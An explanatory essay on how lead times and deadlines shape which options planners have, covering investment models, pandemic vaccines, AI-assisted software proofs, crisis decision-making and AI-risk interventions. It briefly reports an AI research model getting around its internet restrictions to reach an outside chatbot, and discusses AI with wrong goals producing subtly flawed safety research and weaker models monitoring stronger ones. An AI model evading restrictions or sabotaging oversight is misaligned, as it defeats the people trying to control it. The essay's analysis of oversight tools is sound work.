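Economists have asked whether long lead times can reverse the usual advice to wait when the future is uncertain. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) modelled an electricity company deciding when to build new plants and how large to make them. When building took one year, more uncertainty about demand led the company to build later and larger. When it took eight years, the company hardly responded to uncertainty, and for plausible parameter values it built slightly earlier and smaller. According to the paper, Bar-Ilan and William Strange had found a similar effect on timing in *Investment Lags* (1996), using a standard model of irreversible investment.

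A company that waits for demand to rise before building a power plant will be short of power until the plant is finished. The shortage lasts only a year if the plant takes one year to build, but eight years if it takes eight, and the more demand can vary, the worse the shortage may get. In Bar-Ilan and Strange's model, firms could also abandon a project before finishing it, which limited their losses if market conditions worsened.

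The reversal is small, and Aid, Federico and colleagues (2014) note in *Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* that it appears only for particular ranges of values. In the 2002 version of the electricity model, multiplying the uncertainty by five moved the point at which the company invests by only 1%. They also found that, for projects with long lead times, misjudging the trend in demand does much more harm than misjudging how much demand varies around it. If demand grows by 3% a year instead of the expected 2%, a wind farm that takes a year to build will face demand about 1% higher than planned, while a nuclear plant that takes nine years will face demand 9% higher.

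Other models show how much depends on the details:

- Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, modified Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. With short lags, uncertainty discouraged investment. With long ones, a moderate amount encouraged it and a large amount discouraged it.
- Sarkar and Zhang (2013), in *Implementation lag and the investment decision*, started from the conventional result that longer lags and more uncertainty both make investors demand a higher return before committing. They found that this reverses if the investor can undo enough of the project or if its returns grow fast enough.
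- Delaney (2022), in *The Impact of Operational Delay on Irreversible Investment under Knightian Uncertainty*, considered an investor who does not know the odds and plans for the worst plausible case.

In Delaney's model, a lag of δ years multiplies the payoff at which the investor should commit by e^(−gδ), where g is the payoff's yearly growth in the worst case the investor considers. If g is 5%, a lag of four years lowers the threshold by 18%, so the investor commits earlier. If g is −5%, the same lag raises it by 22%. Two cautious investors facing the same lag can therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagree about how bad the worst case is.

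These models are of firms seeking profits or trying to meet demand, and a planner facing a disaster has more to lose from being late than they do. The models support the limited conclusion that a long lead time weakens the case for waiting, but they don't show that uncertainty is generally a reason to hurry.

Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, found that when being first brings an advantage, the risk that a rival will move first reduces the value of waiting and may eliminate it. A town that delays buying land for a wider dike faces this risk if a developer also wants the land.

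### Leaving the choice to future generations

Some people are unsure whether humanity's long-term future will be good, for example because a civilisation spread across space might contain more suffering than happiness. A common reply is that people should prevent extinction now because doing so preserves option value. Extinction is irreversible, but if humanity survives, our descendants can learn more and think for longer before deciding whether to settle space. Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about reducing the risk of suffering on a vast scale, attributes a version of this argument to MacAskill.

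*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the main objection. A future becomes terrible largely because the people or machines in charge are cruel, indifferent or unable to coordinate, which also makes them the least likely to reflect carefully and change course. The post concludes that nobody would use the option to stop in the futures where it would be worth most.

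A calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose settling space is equally likely to be worth 100 or −140, and count both extinction and staying on Earth as 0. If our descendants always settle space, survival is worth −20 on average. If they learn which case they are in and always choose well, it is worth 50. If they always settle space in the good case, but hold back in the bad case with probability s, it is worth

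−20 + 70s,

which is positive only if s is more than about 29%.

Here s is the chance of a wise choice in the bad case, not across all futures. Suppose 80% of good futures have leaders who would choose wisely, but only 5% of bad ones do. Our descendants then have a better than 40% chance of wise leaders overall, but s is 5%, and survival is worth −16.5. Using the overall figure would greatly overstate the option's value.

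Whatever the exact numbers, the objection depends on bad futures usually having bad decision-makers. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, whom the post quotes, think this is plausible. They expect most of the possible harm to come from indifferent or malicious agents, such as an AI system with the wrong goals, and conclude that the option value of survival is small. They still argue, on other grounds, that reducing extinction risk is good. Bad futures could also come from well-meaning people making honest mistakes, which they might well correct. No one has evidence about how common each kind of future would be.

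Lukas Gloor, another writer quoted in the post, accepts much of the objection but still gives option value some weight. Careful people could reduce some dangers even in a future that was going fairly well, and they might discover something that changes which dangers look worst. Gloor thinks this makes preventing extinction considerably more important for people who are unsure about the future, but not overwhelmingly so. The post recommends putting some effort into making the future better if humanity survives, which in the example would mean raising s. It does not suggest that anyone should make extinction more likely.

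The road example avoids this difficulty because the same government waits, learns and chooses. Kreps's rule that extra options never make a set worse rests on a similar assumption, and it can fail when someone else chooses. If our descendants would settle space whatever they learned, giving them that option would lower the value of survival from 0 to −20. One commenter on the post observed that option value works best when the person keeping the options open will also choose among them, and that even then that person's ideals may change.

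DiGiovanni notes that if people settle distant star systems before they have finished reflecting, the distances could make it very hard for them to coordinate on anything they conclude. The deadline for acting on their conclusions would then be the departure of the first settlers, though it could come earlier if AI systems permanently took control from humans.

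## What adds options as a deadline approaches

In December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus, British and American regulators authorised vaccines against it. Until then, vaccines had usually taken ten years or more to develop, and the quickest on record, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four. A pandemic planner in 2019 who expected only a year's warning would therefore have left a new vaccine off the list of options.

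An option can become available again after its latest start date seems to have passed. An emergency or better tools may shorten its lead time. Governments may accept a measure they had always refused. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, some slow projects may become quick.

### How the COVID-19 vaccines came so fast

The American company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health gave their vaccine to the first volunteer on 16 March 2020, 65 days after the genome was published. The final trial, with 30,000 people, began 133 days later. The US regulator authorised the vaccine 144 days after that, or 342 days after the genome was published.

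Government spending saved much of the time that developing a vaccine usually takes. Companies normally finish one stage before paying for the next, because most candidate vaccines fail and stopping early limits the loss. In 2020 governments paid for production lines and ordered hundreds of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. They would have lost most of that money if the vaccines had failed.

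But Moderna also started with results that no emergency budget could have produced in a few weeks. By 2017, researchers studying the MERS virus, a relative of the COVID-19 virus, had worked out how to hold its spike protein in the shape that the immune system needs to recognise. The chemical change that lets a vaccine's RNA get past the body's defences dates from 2005. Money had not been enough where the science was missing, as with HIV, where researchers had spent billions of dollars looking for a vaccine since the 1980s and still didn't have one in 2020.

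The pandemic itself also made vaccines quicker to test. A trial like Moderna's cannot show that a vaccine works until enough unvaccinated volunteers have fallen ill, which took a few months in the autumn of 2020. People preparing for a disaster that has not begun do not have this kind of evidence.

Suppose a vaccine needs five years of basic research, three years of trials and two years to build a factory, for a total of ten years. Emergency funding shortens the trials to one year and pays to build the factory during that year, so the project takes six years. It takes one year only if somebody has already done the research. A planner who saw the vaccine arrive in a year and attributed the whole speedup to urgency would expect the next emergency project to take a year too. If nobody had done the research for that project, the planner would underestimate the time needed by five years.

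In 2021 the G7 governments backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. Speeding up the steps taken in 2020 would not be enough to meet that target. Moderna's vaccine needed two doses 28 days apart, and the US regulator asked for about two months of follow-up after the second, so those two waits alone took nearly 90 days.

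The mission therefore depends on work done before the outbreak. CEPI, a foundation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, wants researchers to develop prototypes for whole families of viruses and keep trial sites ready. It also wants them to find markers in the blood that would let regulators judge a vaccine without waiting for volunteers to fall ill. If this succeeds, the 100 days will be the last part of a project that took many years. A vaccine against a virus from a family that nobody had prepared for would take longer.

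### Faster proofs about software

Better tools can shorten lead times even without an emergency. Most software contains mistakes that attackers can exploit, and no one can test a program on every input. *Formal verification* instead proves mathematically that the program has certain properties, and a computer can check each step of the proof. Until recently, this was so slow that a planner with a two-year horizon would have ruled it out for almost any large program.

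The best-known example is seL4, the kernel, or core, of an operating system. By 2009, people had written 200,000 lines of proof by hand to verify 7,500 lines of code, according to *Proof Statistics* by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a far bigger effort. The AI company and its partner Theorem used the model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The Ukrainian news site РБК-Украина, in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software"), reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and cover 239 entry points. Claude turned existing tests, which try a library on many inputs, into precise statements to prove about all inputs up to a certain size. When it found a bug, it could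 repair the code and prove the new version. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs.

Anthropic compares this with the 20 person-years spent verifying seL4, but the two jobs are only partly comparable. The seL4 team proved that the kernel always does exactly what its specification requires. *seL4*, the team's 2009 paper, explains that this result rules out crashes and also "proves much more". A typical proof in Anthropic's project shows that a test program built from a library cannot crash with a memory error, so a library that always gave the wrong answer could still pass.

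The 20 person-years also include work that nobody would have to repeat. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the part specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years, since the team also had to develop new tools. Trustworthy Systems estimates that redoing everything, including design and programming, would take under ten.

Claude's proofs are stronger than the seL4 team's in one respect. They cover the instructions that the processor runs, while the seL4 team trusted the compiler to translate source code into those instructions without mistakes. Claude's proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, a less common type, but other researchers are already working on the common ones. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete program for x86 processors eight days after Anthropic's announcement.

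A Google DeepMind project is closer to seL4, though it verified an encryption library rather than an operating system. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes how people and AI agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification, so the proof covers what the code does and not just whether it crashes. The agents wrote more than six million lines of proof and flagged 1% of the code for people to review.

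Theorem's *lf-lean* gives a direct estimate of the labour saved. AI models translated 97% of the 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language into another and proved the translations correct. People spent about two days on the six hardest statements, and the models then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken a person three months, about thirty times as long. Textbook material is tidier than most real software, so the saving may be smaller elsewhere.

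In 2024 mathematicians began writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a project they expected to take years. In September 2026 Anthropic published one that Claude had written in 11 days. As with the vaccines, part of the speed came from work that others had already done. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, the proof relied on a shared library of proofs and on files from the mathematicians' own project.

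### What stays slow

Quick proofs don't speed up the other steps of a software project. Someone still has to decide what the program should do and write it down exactly, and *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that this has become the bottleneck. A proof that code meets the wrong specification gives no protection. Users also have to adopt the verified code, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* points out that they may not.

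By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 software flaws, faster than the volunteers and companies who maintain the programs could fix them, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic: Claude Mythos identified 10,000+ software flaws*.

If a share p of a project's lead time L speeds up by a factor k, and the steps follow one another, the new lead time is

L × (1 − p + p/k).

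Suppose verifying a power grid's software takes ten years, eight of them spent on proofs. If AI writes the proofs a hundred times faster, the project takes just over two years, which makes it feasible again for a planner with three years left. It remains infeasible for a planner with eighteen months, because the rest of the work still takes two years however fast AI writes the proofs.

### New tools for checking AI companies

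Better tools can also create new options. A customer who sends a question to an AI company normally cannot tell which model answered it, and an outside evaluator cannot tell whether the model they tested is the one the public uses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a prototype that produces a mathematical proof that a particular model gave a particular reply. An inspector can check the proof for a reply of several hundred words in under half a minute.

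Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per chip as answering normally, so no company would do it for every reply. But if inspectors asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, the extra computing would come to about 7%. This would work only if the company couldn't predict which replies the inspectors would choose. An agreement that depends on such checks became an option only once the checks were possible, and lawmakers or rival companies would still have to agree to it.

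### When politics opens a window

Some measures are quick to carry out but politically impossible. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon studied how American governments come to act on some problems and not others. He concluded that large changes tend to happen when people see a problem as urgent, specialists have a workable proposal ready, and the political mood favours it. He called these moments policy windows and found that they are usually short. Specialists often work on a proposal for years and then wait for a problem to attach it to.

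In Australia, for example, a national committee recommended much stricter gun controls in 1990, including registration of all guns, but several states would not agree. On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Twelve days later the federal government and every state agreed to ban most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns and to register every firearm. The government then bought back and destroyed about 650,000 guns.

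Ministers could agree in twelve days because much of the plan already existed and voters had given a new prime minister, John Howard, a large majority eight weeks earlier. A shock without such conditions may change little. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, a much milder measure, wider background checks for gun buyers, failed in the US Senate.

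Even in Australia, the agreement took time to carry out, and the buyback ran until September 1997, well over a year after the shooting. A shock therefore adds an option only if it comes early enough for people to implement the measure. If the first widely convincing sign of a danger is the disaster itself, it comes too late. Participants in NASA's 2024 asteroid exercise expected a milder form of this problem.

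A short horizon also leaves less time for a window to open. Suppose windows for some measure open at random, once every eight years on average. The chance of at least one is about 71% in ten years but only 22% in two. Windows would have to open five times as often to give the same chance in two years. That could happen if a danger becomes more visible as it approaches, but people who need a window cannot count on it. They can prepare the proposal in advance, because a window that stays open for six months will close before they finish a law that takes a year to draft.

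### Leaving the work to later AI systems

AI may soon be able to do most AI safety research. If so, it might seem wasteful to spend years on problems that AI could later solve in weeks. OpenAI acted on a version of this idea in 2023, when it formed a team to build an automated safety researcher, but it disbanded the team the following year.

The case for waiting is strongest when the main shortage is labour. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) argues that once an AI system can do a job, anyone with enough money can employ as many equally skilled copies as they like. Copies don't need training from their colleagues, which removes the main reason that adding people to a late software project delays it further (Brooks's law). But they still have to coordinate. According to Mereja, the first attempt to have many agents prove Fermat's Last Theorem stalled because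 they lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after they got a shared map of which results depended on which.

How much safety work can wait depends on how long such AI systems will be both useful and controllable. Suppose a safety problem needs 100 researcher-years of work, and a company can run 1,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person. They would finish in about five weeks. If the company has six months before its systems become too powerful to control, they can do five times as much work as the problem needs, and early human research hardly matters. If it has three weeks, they can do only about 58 researcher-years, but 50 researcher-years of earlier human work would let them finish in time. This assumes the researchers can all work in parallel. If some steps have to wait for others, they would get less done in the same time.

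Forethought expects this period to be shorter if advanced AI arrives soon. Early arrival would probably mean that progress was easy and would probably continue quickly, leaving little time to use human-level systems before much more capable ones replaced them. So AI labour is likely to restore the fewest options when the time to act is shortest.

The company also has to be able to trust the results. An AI system with the wrong goals could produce safety research that looks sound but is flawed. This matters less for formal proofs, because a program like Rocq checks every step, whoever wrote it. But nobody has a similar way to check a claim about how a system would behave if people could no longer stop it. Developers can use weaker systems they trust to watch stronger ones, though Forethought expects this to work less well if capabilities rise quickly, because the gap between the two would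 be larger.

### Which problems can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, surveys the wider problems that advanced AI might bring. It responds to the view that the only problem needing attention now is controlling *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human. On this view, nothing else will matter if that fails, and superintelligence can deal with the rest if it succeeds.

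They agreed that some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster, and they saw little reason for most people to prepare for advanced nanotechnology, which they expected to arrive late. But some dangers may arrive before the AI that could deal with them. For instance, a small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and would then also control whatever superintelligence came later.

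Other problems come later but have to be addressed early. The United States and China could agree now that whichever develops superintelligence first will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's resources to a one in five chance of all of them. Once one side has won, it no longer has that reason to share, and better AI cannot restore the uncertainty that made the deal attractive. Similarly, the leaders in office when superintelligence arrives will make many of the decisions about it, and voters can choose them only in earlier elections.

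MacAskill and Moorhouse also doubted that superintelligence would greatly speed up founding institutions or negotiating treaties. To show how much this matters, the table applies the earlier formula to three projects that each now take five years, using invented figures for the share of that time that AI can speed up.

| Project | Share AI can speed up | Years needed if AI is 10 times faster | Years needed if AI is 1,000 times faster |
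|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that software is secure | 95% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Building a power station | 40% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Negotiating a treaty | 20% | 4.1 | 4.0 |

For a planner with two years, AI makes the proofs feasible again but not the construction or the diplomacy, even if it becomes another hundred times faster. The share of the work that AI can speed up could rise. Robots might speed up construction, though somebody has to build the robots first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI diplomats could find agreements that people would miss, but governments would still have to accept advice from machines, and that trust may take years to develop.

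Some preparation makes later AI labour more useful instead of competing with it. People can collect the data a system will need, define the questions precisely, and change the rules that stop civil servants from using the best models. In the example with three weeks of useful AI labour, preparation that let the work start three weeks earlier would double the amount done.

### When the gains outpace the losses

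An option's *slack* is the time left before its latest start date:

slack = D − t − L,

where D is the deadline, t the present and L the lead time. Each year that passes uses up a year of slack. The slack therefore grows only if the lead time falls by more than a year per year.

Suppose better tools halve lead times every h years. A lead time L then falls by about 0.69 × L/h years per year, which is faster than the deadline approaches if L is greater than 1.44h. If lead times halve every two years, options that take more than about 2.9 years gain slack and shorter ones lose it. If part of an option's lead time cannot shrink, such as treaty negotiations, the remaining part must exceed about 2.9 years for the option to gain slack.

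For the six interventions from earlier, which take between half a year and twelve years, this rate of progress helps a planner whose deadline is ten years away. The twelve-year option becomes feasible again after about nine months, when its lead time and the time left are both about 9.25 years. If the deadline is two years away, no option becomes feasible again. After a year, the four-year option still takes 2.8 years, and only one year is left. Lead times would have to halve about every six months for that option to become feasible again.

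The calculation changes if the same progress also brings the deadline closer, as it may with AI. Suppose the deadline is six years away, and a research project and a treaty would each take five, so both have a year of slack. Over the next year, advances in AI bring the deadline a year closer, so only four years remain. The research project now takes two years, which leaves two years of slack, but the treaty takes four and a half and is no longer possible. If a new option that takes less than four years has been invented in the meantime, the planner again has two options, but the new one replaces the treaty only if it does what the treaty would have done.

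A planner can wait for better tools, as for better information, only until the option's latest start date at the present speed.

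## How time pressure affects the options decision-makers see

Decision-makers choose from the options they have noticed and examined, which are usually only part of the feasible set. A short deadline can shrink the list they choose from, because it rules out slow interventions and leaves less time to find faster ones. People under pressure may also use the time they have poorly. Much of the evidence comes from international crises, because governments keep records of what their leaders wrote and said.

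### Europe in July 1914

On 28 June 1914 an assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary took almost four weeks to send Serbia an ultimatum, and twelve days later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were all at war. In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used European leaders' messages to study how they saw their choices as stress increased.

He expected decision-makers to mention time more often and to concentrate on the immediate future. He also compared the alternatives they saw for their own countries, their allies and their adversaries. Coders classified statements in diplomatic documents from five governments, and their agreement was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

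To test the first idea, Holsti divided the crisis into twelve periods with roughly equal amounts of text, ranked them by how often leaders treated time as important, and checked whether the periods from 29 July onwards ranked above the earlier ones. If five of the twelve periods fall in that last week, chance alone would put all five at the top about one time in 800. But such a test shows only a correlation. Armies were mobilising that week, so leaders had good reason to write more about time.

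George (1986), in *The Impact of Crisis-Induced Stress on Decision Making*, quotes Holsti's later summary of the results. Time pressure became more important, and attention shifted to immediate consequences. Leaders thought that they and their allies had few alternatives, and fewer as stress grew, but that their adversaries remained fairly free to choose. As a result, the leaders felt less responsible for what happened.

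Kaiser Wilhelm II told the Tsar that only Russia could still prevent a disaster, and he believed that Britain could calm the crisis at once by refusing to help Russia and France. Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, wrote that mediation could begin as soon as Germany would "press the button". If each man was right about the other's country, both underestimated what their own countries could do.

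Such statements may have been tactics, since a leader who claims to have no choice puts pressure on the other side to give way. Holsti checked the most private documents, including the Kaiser's marginal notes, and found much the same pattern. But the set of documents that reached him could still be biased. Levy and Vasquez point out in *The Outbreak of the First World War* that governments published their papers to show that they were not to blame.

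Some of the constraints were real. Russia's generals had no plan for mobilising against Austria-Hungary alone. When Wilhelm asked at the last minute to attack only in the east, his chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise an army of a million men. Jack Levy concludes that leaders had a little room for manoeuvre at the start of the crisis and less as it went on.

Other constraints were imaginary. In the final week, leaders increasingly believed that their enemies could and would cripple them with a sudden blow, though no country was capable of this. They were acting on a much tighter deadline than the real one. According to Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914* (2018), all the great powers had feared before the crisis that a major war was inevitable, so July's time pressure cannot explain all of their pessimism.

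### Cuba in October 1962

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His advisers wanted to act before the missiles were ready to fire. Kennedy kept the discovery secret for six days while they argued about what to do.

At the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, most of President Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Allison, 1969) lists six responses they came to consider: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, an air strike and a blockade. Support for an air strike fell during the week, and on 22 October Kennedy announced a blockade, which left the stronger measures available for later. The president's brother Robert wrote in his memoir, *Thirteen Days*, that if they had been forced to decide in twenty-four hours, they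 would have chosen something much riskier.

Even with the extra days, Kennedy and his advisers did not correct every mistake. Kennedy was interested in a small strike on the missiles alone, but the Air Force had planned a much larger one and could not promise to destroy every missile. Allison argues that the small strike was more practical than this advice suggested. The advisers also did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, and they would not have learned this from more discussion.

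The strain also affected members of the group. A senior official told George that two important advisers had become passive and unable to do their jobs. Others took over their work, and historians generally rate the group's performance highly.

Leaders had more time in 1962 than in 1914, but other differences could also explain why one crisis ended peacefully and the other in war. In 1962, nuclear weapons gave Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a much stronger reason to be careful, and only two great powers had to reach an agreement. Leaders also read each other differently in the two crises. Winter (2003), in *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises*, found that British and German reports in 1914 increasingly exaggerated the other side's talk of power and played down their own side's. American and Soviet newspapers in 1962 showed a contrasting pattern. Nathan (2011), in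 *The Missile Crisis*, warns that the Cuban crisis has become a misleading model of how governments make foreign policy.

### Threat, time and surprise

Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, defined a crisis as a situation that threatens a government's most important goals, leaves little time to respond and takes the government by surprise. Varying these three conditions gives eight kinds of situation. In the four with a serious threat, he expected governments to decide in different ways:

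| Time to decide | Did leaders expect it? | How Hermann expected them to decide | Example for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | No | A few top officials decide with little new information | Attack on South Korea, 1950 |
| Long | No | They search widely and consider new ideas | Britain ends its aid to Greece and Turkey, 1947 |
| Short | Yes | They use an existing plan with small changes | Blockade of Berlin, 1948 |
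| Long | Yes | Agencies bargain over rival proposals | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |

The decision to send ground troops to Korea came less than five days after President Truman's first meeting on the attack. The 1947 case led to the Marshall Plan, an American programme to rebuild Europe, within fifteen weeks. Hermann offered the expected differences as hypotheses, and individual examples cannot confirm them.

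In a 1979 article reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008), Michael Brecher reports that short decision times went together with high threat in Hermann's own simulations, but surprise was not significantly related to either. Brecher dropped surprise from the definition and replaced "short" time with "finite" time. In the Berlin crisis of 1961, which lasted three months, leaders were affected by knowing that they could not put off a decision forever.

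Brecher also tested 23 hypotheses about crises against Israel's decisions in 1967 and 1973, and more than two thirds were supported. Decision-makers tended to search more for options as stress increased, whereas a simple account of narrowing predicts that they would search less. He and a second specialist recorded which decisions had no precedent in Israel's earlier crises. The share without precedent rose with stress, from none of five decisions at the lowest level to three of nine at the second, four of eleven at the third and eight of twelve at the peak.

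Pressure may have made Israel's leaders more inventive, but 13 of the 20 decisions they made after the peak, when stress was falling, were still unprecedented. Their problems had probably become less familiar, which could explain the new decisions regardless of stress. The figures also cover only the options they chose, and a government can choose something new after considering few alternatives.

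### Evidence from experiments

Experiments can separate time pressure from other features of a crisis. Shapiro and Gilbert (1975), in *Crisis Management*, reviewed over a hundred studies for the US Defense Department. They concluded that people who feel short of time consider fewer alternatives, often decide before they have to and are more likely to choose wrongly. They set a fairly low bar for evidence, treating a finding as established if at least two sound studies supported it and it seemed to apply outside the laboratory.

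Stress can narrow the search for options even without a deadline. In *Decision Making Under Stress* (1987), the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students multiple-choice problems on a computer, with no time limit, and led some of them to expect electric shocks. Those students were more likely to answer before looking at all the alternatives, and looked at them in a less orderly way. This is some of the clearest evidence that part of the narrowing comes from the decision-maker, although choosing an answer from a list is much easier than inventing a response to a crisis.

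A shorter search can also be sensible. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1988), Payne, Bettman and Johnson asked people to choose between gambles, sometimes with only 15 seconds to decide. People under pressure read faster and looked at less of the information. In the researchers' computer simulations, simple rules that ignored much of the information did better under a tight limit than a careful comparison that ran out of time.

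Experience helps too. In *Take the First* (2003), Johnson and Raab showed 85 handball players scenes from matches and asked what the player with the ball should do. The options that came to mind first were better on average than the later ones, so players who listed more options had more chances to reject a good one. These players had faced similar situations many times, unlike a president deciding about nuclear missiles.

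Psychologists often describe the effect of stress as an upside-down U, in which moderate stress improves performance and severe stress damages it. George accepts the general shape but notes that the turning point varies between people, tasks and occasions. Shapiro and Gilbert listed the location of the turning point among the questions research had not settled. A researcher who does not know where it lies can fit the curve to almost any result, so the curve is not much use for predicting how a particular government will behave.

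One well-known result about time pressure failed to replicate in a larger test. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people gave more money to a shared project when they had to decide within ten seconds. *Registered Replication Report: Rand, Greene, and Nowak (2012)* (2017) combines the results of 21 laboratories that repeated the experiment. Contributions were 0.37 percentage points lower under time pressure, whereas in the original data they were 8.6 points higher. About two thirds of the people under pressure missed the time limit. A large difference appeared only when the researchers excluded everyone who had broken the timing rules, probably because people who decide quickly differ from those who don't. The experiment concerned generosity, not the search for options, but any study that excludes slow participants can mistake such differences between people for an effect of time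 pressure.

### Minutes to decide on a nuclear launch

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in perhaps half that time. Much of this is gone before a leader can decide anything:

time to decide = flight time − time to detect and assess the attack − time to send the order and launch.

Suppose detection and assessment take ten minutes, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes eight. A president then has twelve minutes to decide how to respond if the incoming missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, and none if it takes fifteen. In his memoir *An American Life* (1990), Ronald Reagan complained that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

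The warning may also be false. In November 1979, American computers displayed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training exercise into the system. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably involve far more missiles. With a few more minutes, officers can check one set of sensors against another, which may be their most valuable option.

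The deadline of a few minutes applies mainly to missiles in silos, which an attack could destroy. American submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. The president could therefore wait, but may give that option little thought if advisers present the choice as launching the silo missiles or losing them.

Some proposals would remove this pressure. A government could decide never to launch on a warning alone, or it could retire its silo missiles, as former US defence secretary William Perry has recommended. It could also store warheads away from the missiles, so that a launch takes hours or days to prepare.

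Critics of removing warheads from missiles worry about a race to put them back. If this takes 24 hours, a country that starts an hour before its rival will have an hour in which only its own missiles are ready. Leaders might feel as rushed as before, only earlier in the crisis. A policy of not launching on warning avoids this race, but an enemy could not easily verify it and might not believe it.

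Holsti similarly thought in 1965 that being able to delay would help only if leaders expected to gain more by waiting than by acting at once, and believed that their adversaries felt the same way. By that test, submarines that can survive an attack are only part of the solution, because each government also has to convince the other that it is willing to wait.

### How much of the narrowing is real

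Suppose a government with plenty of time has ten feasible options and considers all of them. With little time, only five are feasible, and it considers two. The loss of eight options can be divided between the deadline and the poorer search in more than one way. If the deadline acts first, it removes five options and the poorer search removes three. If the poorer search acts first, it removes six and the deadline removes two. The results differ because three options are both infeasible under the deadline and overlooked by the poorer search.

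It is more useful to count the three feasible options that the government is overlooking now, because a better search could still find them. In 1914 the overlooked options included further mediation, at least until the armies began to move. By the time Wilhelm asked for a war only in the east, his government mostly lacked options rather than overlooking them, because nobody had prepared a plan for one.

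It can be hard to tell which kind of loss has occurred when the deadline is itself a judgement. In the crisis before the Gulf War, Colin Powell, the top US military officer, suggested containing Iraq with economic and military pressure, which he thought might take a year or two. Paul (1995), in *Time Pressure and War Initiation*, recounts that President George H. W. Bush replied that there was not enough time politically. Bush had considered the option and rejected it because he expected support for military action to fade. Whether the option was infeasible depends on how long that support would have lasted, which is unknown because the war began first.

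Plans prepared in advance can shorten the search for options and the lead time. In April 1948 the American commander in Germany proposed an airlift in case the Soviet Union blocked the roads to Berlin. When it did so in June, he called for an airlift to begin the next day. But George warns that governments in a hurry may apply such plans without adapting them to the situation. Shapiro and Gilbert found that established groups handle crises better than new ones, and recommended doing everything possible to gain time before a decision.

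Decision-makers are also more likely to choose an option that already has a plan. In 1914 the Tsar hesitated and at one point tried to mobilise against Austria-Hungary alone. His generals had a detailed plan only for mobilising against both Austria-Hungary and Germany, and he agreed to it within a day.

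## Interventions against AI risk, sorted by the time they need

A government or company that lists its options before a crisis is less likely to overlook one when it has to hurry. Asteroid planners can look up roughly how long each response takes, but the estimates for AI are scattered and often rough, and some are only guesses based on how long similar things took.

Forethought sorted some strategies by three dates on which AI might become able to do all AI research without people: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Detailed plans that rely on techniques already available are most valuable if the date is 2027. Recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building up AI safety research in China are more valuable if it is 2035 or 2045, because they take years to have an effect. Forethought did not say how many years each strategy needs. Some of those figures can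 come from companies' own accounts, security researchers, and the history of laws and treaties.

### Up to a year

The quickest intervention is to stop a model that is already running. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring system flagged this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that someone had to stop the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

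Less than two months later, OpenAI had a central system for stopping its research models. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job needs the system's permission before its model can produce anything, so stopping the model does not depend on the job obeying an order. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* ("OpenAI Has Introduced the Control Room System"), if the system fails, the most advanced models cannot produce output until someone repairs the system.

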